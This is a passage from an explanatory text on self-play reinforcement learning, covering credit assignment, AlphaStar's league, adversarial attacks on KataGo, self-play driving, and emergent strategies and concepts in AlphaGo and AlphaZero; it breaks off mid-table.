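Credit for a plan that takes minutes to succeed thus has to come through the value function. In hide-and-seek, γ was 0.998 and the seekers stood still for the first 96 steps. If a hider moved a box at the start, a change in value when the seekers were released added only about 0.6% of its size to the credit for that move. The hiders could learn to build shelters much more easily if the value estimates already rose during construction.

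To test how much the quality of these estimates matters, Baker and colleagues restricted the value function in one experiment to what the agent itself could observe. Normally, it had access to the full state of the world during training. They left the reward and the policy's information unchanged. With the same computing budget, training never got past the third of six stages of strategy, in which the seekers use ramps to get into the hiders' shelters. The hiders never learned the fourth-stage strategy of moving the ramps away and locking them.

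A possible reason is that the restricted value function could not respond to events out of sight. If a seeker drags a ramp towards a shelter behind a wall, the hiders' chances drop immediately, but an estimate based on what a hider sees may not change until the seeker appears. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the agents might have learned more with longer training. Still, the value function strongly affected how much they learned from the same reward in a given time.

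OpenAI investigated the time span of credit assignment by varying the horizon, which it calculated as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes, and 12 minutes requires a γ of about 0.9998. OpenAI took a skilled agent that it had trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training copies of it with different horizons, one of them unchanged for comparison. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, up to the longest that OpenAI tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller.

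Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps, and OpenAI concluded that its training method could assign credit accurately over periods that long. But the agent was already skilled, and its shaped reward included gold, towers and many other things it could gain within those minutes. The experiment doesn't show that an unskilled agent could connect an early decision with a win 40 minutes later.

### Whether a result is too little to learn from

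A system can learn strategy from wins and losses alone. AlphaZero is a clear example. A more modest one is the small Dota 2 agent that OpenAI trained this way, which learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. For this run, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour. With a three-minute horizon, a win 40 minutes away would have counted for less than two millionths of its value.

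The objection is much stronger if it is about how many games and processors the method needs. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or about 19 million games if it played them at a steady rate. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and only 64 newer ones to train the networks.

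Human knowledge can greatly reduce the number of games a system needs to improve, at least at first. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (Buchner, 2025) compares AlphaZero with FUSc#, a chess program from the Free University of Berlin. Its developers designed the evaluation function by hand and used reinforcement learning only to tune the numbers in it. FUSc# improved considerably after just 119 games, but its rating peaked at about 2000 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player.

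The systems without search also needed huge amounts of experience, partly because their advantage estimates were noisy. OpenAI Five averaged over batches of one to three million time steps. Baker and colleagues normally used batches of 64,000 short chunks of play, and training never converged with batches of 16,000 or fewer. OpenAI couldn't greatly reduce the amount of experience needed by reusing data. In small-scale tests, using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and data that was only a few minutes old slowed it significantly.

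Agents can need a lot of experience to learn even when rewards are frequent. The hide-and-seek agents received a reward at every step after the preparation phase, yet they needed about 132 million episodes to reach the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues suspect this was because the reward was not directly aligned with the behaviour that emerged. Being out of sight, for example, is only loosely connected with locking a ramp at the other end of the play area.

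All these systems could practice so much because they played in simulations, where it is easy to run another game. How much a system can learn from a game also depends on its opponent. In a game without draws, the result provides one bit of information if the players are equally strong, but only about 0.08 bits on average if one of them wins 99% of the time.

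## What the opponent adds to the reward, and where that fails

AlphaZero earned the same +1 for a win throughout training, but winning became far harder because its opponent was another copy of AlphaZero. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call a sequence of tasks that arises this way an *autocurriculum*. They illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, where one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go, and each improvement by one player then creates a new problem for the other.

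In an ordinary *curriculum*, researchers choose the sequence of tasks. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with self-play, in which the skill of the agent's training opponent depended only on the agent's own progress. Generals.io is an online war game in which each player tries to capture the opponent's base, the general, on a grid that is mostly hidden. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained agent hardly ever captures the enemy general by accident, so the researchers first placed the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart, then widened the distance in preset stages to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

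### Why an equal opponent teaches most

Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that an agent wins with probability p. A good value function predicts p at the start of the game. If the agent wins, the result is 1 − p better than predicted, and if it loses, the result is p worse. The average squared difference is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is the variance of the result. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

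In 100 games against an opponent that wins 99% of the time, the agent can expect 99 losses, each 0.01 worse than predicted, and one win that is 0.99 better. The losses teach it almost nothing, and the win may have been luck. Against an equal opponent, every result differs from the prediction by 0.5, and the agent has about 50 wins to compare with about 50 losses. Self-play keeps the agent's chance of winning close to 50% without any effort from the designers, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

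Besides having high variance, the result has to depend on what the players do. Two players who toss a coin each win half the time, but neither ever gets better at it.

### Simulated wrestlers

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration. Simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" competed in a three-dimensional world with realistic physics. In the sumo contest, an agent won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received a reward of 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both received −1,000 for a draw. The humanoids learned to take a stable stance and to knock each other down with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In another contest, one humanoid blocked the way with a raised hand, and the other eventually learned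 to duck.

No term in the reward referred to ducking or dodging. But the agents did not learn from wins and losses alone, because an agent that cannot stand up will not win a wrestling match by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an *exploration reward* for basic skills such as standing and moving, and faded it out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. The reward at each step was

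r = αs + (1 − α)R

where s is the exploration reward, R is the result (zero until the last step), and α falls from 1 to 0.

When Bansal and colleagues left the exploration reward in place throughout training, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and clearly lost to agents trained mainly on the match result. The researchers credit the natural curriculum of competition for the difference, but both groups trained against opponents that were also learning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that keeping a shaped reward can hold agents back than that competition helped.

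Some of what the agents learned was useful outside the contest. In a test with simulated wind and no opponent, an agent trained in sumo stayed upright for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

Bansal and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the training opponent. Agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent did worst. Humanoids trained this way won 25% of their sumo matches against agents trained in other ways, while humanoids that faced opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. Opponents from all of training were less useful to humanoids (35%) but best for ants (50%), possibly because a humanoid from early in training just falls over, whereas an untrained ant is still an obstacle.

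### Rock, paper, scissors

Training against the latest opponent may not improve the learner, even if the two are exactly as strong as each other. If an agent always plays rock, a successor trained to beat it will play paper, the next one scissors, and the one after that rock. Each version beats its predecessor, yet the fourth is no better than the first. Games in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are called *non-transitive*. As Leibo and colleagues point out, an autocurriculum in such a game can repeat the same few challenges forever. Forgetting can cause the same problem in other games, since a network that no longer meets an old strategy may lose its defence against it.

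*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, avoids this by training each new version against all of its predecessors. Suppose the first version plays rock and the second plays paper. The best reply to an even mixture of the two is paper again, because it beats rock and draws with paper. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the next version switches to scissors, the two after it also play scissors, and then rock does equally well. The versions still cycle through the three moves, but each cycle takes longer, and the share of each move approaches one third.

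In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose each option a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all versions converges to such an equilibrium, and a player who uses it cannot be exploited. The latest version alone lacks this protection because it always plays the same one of rock, paper or scissors.

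### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has a great many such cycles, so AlphaStar's designers built on fictitious play. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the ordinary version wastes many games on old opponents that the agent beats almost every time. They instead chose opponent B for agent A with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is A's chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all candidates C. Their usual weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where the exponent p controls how strongly it favours difficult opponents. For agents that were struggling, they used f(x) = x(1 − x), the variance from the calculation above. If there are three opponents and p is 2, for example, the games divide up as follows:

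| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Ordinary fictitious play | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The usual weighting, (1 − x)^p, makes it hard for an agent to ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy. An agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to one has an average win rate of 99%, so ordinary fictitious play would do little to change it. With this weighting, every game would be against the opponent it loses to.

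The *league* was the collection of agents in training and frozen copies of earlier ones. The *main agents* were the agents DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, chosen with the weighting above. The other 15% were against main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters. *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then restarted from the policy that imitated humans, to look for another weakness. *League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

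Exploiters and main agents earned the same reward for winning, but the exploiters became specialists, mainly because they faced different opponents and were repeatedly restarted. Their strategies were often easy to beat. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. The league contained more exploiters than main agents, which explains some of the difference.

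To measure what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The Elo gain may be somewhat inflated, because many of the test opponents came from a full league and probably played much like the exploiters these agents had trained against.

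The experiments also show that plain self-play learned quickly but forgot a lot. It reached 1,519 Elo, close to the 1,540 of a mixture of self-play and prioritised fictitious play, and far above the 1,143 of ordinary fictitious play. But its lowest win rate against any past version averaged only 46% over training, compared with around 70% for the other methods.

AlphaStar's public ranking doesn't establish how exploitable it was. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly.

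### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

Self-play tests an agent only in the positions its opponents reach. If no copy of the tic-tac-toe agent opens on an edge square, the values for those positions stay at 0, however many games it plays. Go has far more positions, and a neural network has to estimate the value of nearly all of them from similar ones.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for bad guesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with some hand-made input features and extra prediction tasks that speed up training. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, the *adversary*, against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary also used an AlphaZero-style search, but it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's network instead of its own. It started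 with random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally KataGo with more and more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. After Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing in such situations, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained a new one.

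The new one found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Its results against KataGo without the ban on passing were:

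| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

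The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. This cycle is an exception to an earlier argument, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. It also shows how much behaviour depends on the opponent. KataGo learned to play Go well by learning to win against copies of itself, whereas the adversary learned to win against KataGo without learning to play well.

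The adversary had an arguably unfair advantage, since it could query KataGo's network without limit while KataGo could not adapt. But people can use the attack without that access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, enough to make a human professional practically certain to win. Other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and others trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 simulations per move.

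### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the attack under way. After this training, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

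Later versions of KataGo had more than twice as much of this training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked these versions and tested two further defences. For one of them, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games against the latest attacker. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New attackers beat all three defences:

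| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

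In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. To a human player, the differences are minor and the defence is equally easy each time, but the networks did not generalise from one variation to the next.

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, but it won only 4% of games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But attacks take a lot of computing power to produce. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

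Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and way of evaluating positions gives a program little reason to explore. Their evidence is indirect. The vision transformer has the weakness too, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause, but deep learning in general still could be. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, but did not test this. Their nine rounds of training resembled AlphaStar's use of main exploiters, with far less variety, and were not enough to remove the weakness.

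### What matches against people can show

OpenAI Five trained mostly against its current self, along with a selection of past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it lost only 42 of its 7,257 games against members of the public. Those losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

OpenAI Five's 0.6% loss rate is good evidence that it was much stronger than typical opponents, but weaker evidence that it had no hidden flaws. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the ring attack before a program did. Nobody trained a program to beat OpenAI Five during the trial. The teams it faced played ordinary Dota 2, and it could have lost much more often to a team that knew what to look for.

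A human opponent with time to experiment is a harder test. In Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces, a predictable player is easy to exploit, much as in rock-paper-scissors. The program DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon internet platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a later program, Ataraxos, which played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer. A veteran of the world championships calls him the best Stratego player ever. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and they chose a long series partly so that he could look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Such a series tests exploitability much better than games against strangers, although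 20 games are far fewer than an adversary in Go needs for training.

The Generals.io agent was tested for longer. Over two months, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, always against its current self, without a league or data from human games. They rewarded it only for the result, with both players receiving 0 if a game reached 2,048 turns.

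So a league is not always necessary, even in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, with a grid of at most 23 by 23 cells and only a few kinds of move. The Go experiments also needed an opponent trained for the purpose to find the weakness in a program that had been beating everyone else.

### Driving among copies

Researchers have also applied self-play to simulated driving, where copies of the same policy control the surrounding traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that this creates an autocurriculum, because the traffic improves along with the policy and the situations get harder without anyone designing them. But driving is not a zero-sum game. A car gains nothing when another one crashes, so the reward does not particularly encourage copies to expose each other's weaknesses, and they may learn to accommodate those weaknesses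 instead.

There is also no winner, so the designers have to decide what to reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, based on reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road, with a more complex one that adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. The researchers trained policies with each reward for up to 100 billion agent steps, then tested them among copies of themselves and among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for adjusting speed to the car in front. The policies performed differently in the two kinds of traffic, and more training did not close the gap.

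The best-known system of this kind is Gigaflow, from the paper *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, which accumulated 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days. The weights of its reward terms varied during training, and the policy received them as an input, so one policy learned to drive in many different ways. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits this variety with helping Gigaflow cope with unfamiliar traffic. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, this variety stops the agent from meeting only one kind of opponent. *SHRED* (2026) describes another way to add variety, by training cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own rewards and ways of moving.

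Varied rewards do not remove the problem entirely. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They crossed intersections without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane in the researchers' test scenarios. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. One would expect this overreliance from a policy that has only driven among copies of itself.

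It is also unclear whether a policy always learns more from driving among copies of itself than among simpler traffic. In an experiment described in *DriveZero* (2026), one policy controlled a single car in training, while another trained by self-play, controlling that car and up to ten others. Self-play had no consistent advantage over six evaluations, even though the self-play policies had trained for twice as many updates.

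## Unforeseen strategies in Go and chess

The ring attack on KataGo shows that self-play can leave serious weaknesses, but self-play is better known for producing moves that surprised experts. Their surprise depends on what they expected and reveals little about how the program came to play the move, though people often take it as proof that the program invented something.

### When a strategy is emergent

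A strategy is *emergent* if it passes three tests:

- The reward did not name it.
- The training data did not show it.
- The designers did not script it.

The tic-tac-toe agent's fork passes the reward, data and script tests. The way OpenAI Five's heroes spread out across the lanes fails the reward test because of the lane penalty. AlphaStar's conventional build orders fail the data test, and OpenAI Five's purchases fail the script test.

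A strategy can be emergent, surprising to experts, or new to human play, and these are separate properties. The agent's fork is emergent, although it is neither surprising nor new. A program that copied an obscure move from an old game could surprise experts without inventing anything.

The data test is the hardest to apply. Checking whether the data contained the same idea is more useful than checking for the same move in the same position. Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is new, so almost any move would pass the second check.

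### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. This is easiest near the edge, because the edge already closes off one side. A stone on the third line from the edge is good for securing points along the edge, while a stone on the fourth line has more influence over the centre.

On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee Sedol. With move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. This move is called a shoulder hit, and players usually make it on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. The opponent then gets a strip of points along the edge, and the attacker gets a row of stones facing the centre. A shoulder hit on the fifth line concedes a wider strip, which conventional teaching considered too much to give up so early in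 the game.

Commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. AlphaGo won the game, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says it played several creative moves that surprised the experts. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying of one of AlphaGo's moves, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

According to a professional player's account published by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose move 37. This number apparently came from the network trained to predict human experts' moves. It is an estimate of how often a strong human would play there, not of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. The estimate is rough because a network is trained on few examples of anything so rare.

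The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that Move 37 must have had a very high value in the search to overcome its low starting probability. This value came partly from a value network and partly from quick simulated games played to the end. Because the search involved chance, AlphaGo might have played a different move if it had faced the same position again.

Move 37 passes the reward test because AlphaGo's reward depended only on the result of the game. It passes the script test because nobody had programmed AlphaGo to play shoulder hits on the fifth line. The low probability that the network gave the move is evidence that it also passes the data test, since the probability would have been higher if the expert games had contained many such moves in similar positions.

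But AlphaGo had learned from those games to imitate experts before it played against itself, and the imitation helped determine which moves its search examined. The Google Arts & Culture account is therefore wrong to describe this version's decisions as free of human tradition and teaching. AlphaGo did not copy move 37 from people, but the match can't show whether self-play alone would have led to it.

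### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo, again playing Black, was ahead when Lee wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre with move 78. AlphaGo reportedly gave this move, too, a probability of about one in ten thousand. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79. He said the value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that professionals considered plainly bad, and resigned after move 180.

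Many professionals called move 78 "divine", but it may have worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly. In June 2016, AlphaGo developer Aja Huang said that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that the program would now answer the move correctly and keep Black's advantage.

Nobody had rewarded AlphaGo's bad moves, shown it examples of them or scripted them. In that sense they were as emergent as move 37, although it would be odd to call them a strategy. The three tests concern where a behaviour came from, not whether it helps to win. A single game is weak evidence either way on whether a move helps. AlphaGo won the second game, but move 37 may not be the reason.

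### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero removed the uncertainty about human data. It skipped the expert games and began with completely random play (Google DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0 while using about a twelfth of the computing power.

That result does not show how much difference the human games made, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to imitate experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo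 Zero's network did, but it played worse.

The clearest evidence of what AlphaGo Zero learned comes from *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner moves that people have worked out over centuries. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* shows when human joseki appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and which corner sequences it played most often at various stages.

After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it preferred a sequence common among professionals, in which one player invades the corner at the point three lines from each edge. It later dropped this version in favour of a new variation. DeepMind spokesperson Jon Fildes told Scientific American that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer a series of variants that were "previously unknown".

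The familiar and the new joseki both pass all three tests. AlphaGo Zero's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, it had no human games to copy, and nobody gave it corner sequences. The familiar joseki are arguably more informative because people and the program found them independently. The most likely explanation is that the rules of Go make these sequences good.

AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about *ladders*, in which one player chases a group of stones, often across the whole board, by repeatedly threatening to capture it. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late, possibly because it had to learn to relate stones in distant parts of the board, whereas a person can grasp the repeating pattern from an explanation.

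### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's reputation in chess began with a 100-game match against Stockfish in which it lost no games. It won 25 games with White, which moves first, and only 3 with Black. Silver and colleagues also had the two programs play 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead from every opening. It had discovered all 12 in self-play.

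Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the first match. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend more time on difficult moves. Stockfish ran 64 search threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions, which is little for a program that examines so many. The hardware was also hard to compare, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

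The full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, answered most of these objections, though the difference in hardware remained. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo, half of what the first match suggested. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a book of prepared openings.

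Experts who studied AlphaZero's chess games were most interested in how it gave up pawns or pieces for advantages that might take dozens of moves to have an effect, such as trapping the opponent's pieces in passive positions. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, in their book *Game Changer*, also described how it advanced the pawns at the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, conventionally worth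 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice leaves White better off with the pawn on its new square, but would lose if the pawn had not moved.

A program that adds up piece values registers an immediate loss of 3 points, and needs other evaluation terms or a deep search to find the compensation. AlphaZero's value estimate was trained on game results, so if such positions tended to lead to wins, the estimate for them became high despite the missing queen.

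AlphaZero's sacrifices pass all three tests for emergence, although grandmasters had been giving up material for long-term advantages well before. AlphaZero did this more often than they did, and in positions where they would not have expected it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Expert descriptions of style are subjective, so researchers have also examined the network itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether the network had learned concepts that people use. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

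As a chess position passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict human concepts from these numbers, such as whether a player still has both bishops (1 if so, 0 if not). They fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turned the sum into a probability. If the probe gives the right answer for positions it was not fitted on, the layer contains the information in an easily accessible form.

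Each probe used up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation function and a list of 116 others. Separate probes covered every layer and many stages of training. Probes for many concepts did poorly on the untrained network, so the information did not simply come from the way the program encodes the board. Their accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly.

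A probe can find information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's value estimate v from human concepts. In the simplest version, they used only the difference d in the number of each type of piece:

v ≈ tanh(w₁d(pawns) + w₂d(knights) + w₃d(bishops) + w₄d(rooks) + w₅d(queens) + b)

Here b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. By about 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as 9 pawns for a queen, though nobody had programmed AlphaZero to value a queen above a pawn. In a broader version of the formula, material and space started to matter after about 2,000 steps, while king safety and mobility became important only around 32,000. These results are still correlations, but they connect the concepts to the network's output.

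Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training by studying 100 games between each pair, before he had seen the other results. The 16,000-step version often misjudged the value of pieces in exchanges, and it lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, drew 20 games and lost one. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety, since the weaker version underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices. The 128,000-step version could sometimes accept the same kind of sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. So the sacrifices became common enough to notice while they worked against the opponents of the time, and some failed once defence improved, as one would expect in an autocurriculum.

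### Different routes to good openings

AlphaZero's openings developed in the opposite direction from those of people. *Entropy* measures how widely a player's choices are spread, and 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves. McGrath and colleagues report these figures for White's first move:

| Player | Entropy | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
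| AlphaZero after 1 million steps | 2.86 bits | about 7 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | about 3.7 |

Human players at first nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares and gradually accepted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves and eliminated most of them. It learned the basic openings quickly. The network gave four common replies to the king's pawn opening a combined probability of 20% at first, about the same after 25,000 training steps, and 80% by 60,000.

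McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero several times from different random weights. In the Ruy Lopez, an old chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good, one of which is the Berlin defence. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave the alternative a probability of 85 to 90%. The reward and the rules were the same in all four runs, so the difference must have come from chance.

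### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can only detect concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people might not know, and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that can be compared with the activations in one layer. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. They then looked for a v that satisfied

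v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present throughout the preferred line. Many lists can satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of the numbers to zero. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

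The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the resulting concepts.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether another program could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they present, the student improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

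The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passed fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human ones, but someone may still have had the idea before.

Four grandmasters then took part in the study. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, but the published results are anonymous. Each grandmaster solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players what the concepts were.

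| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
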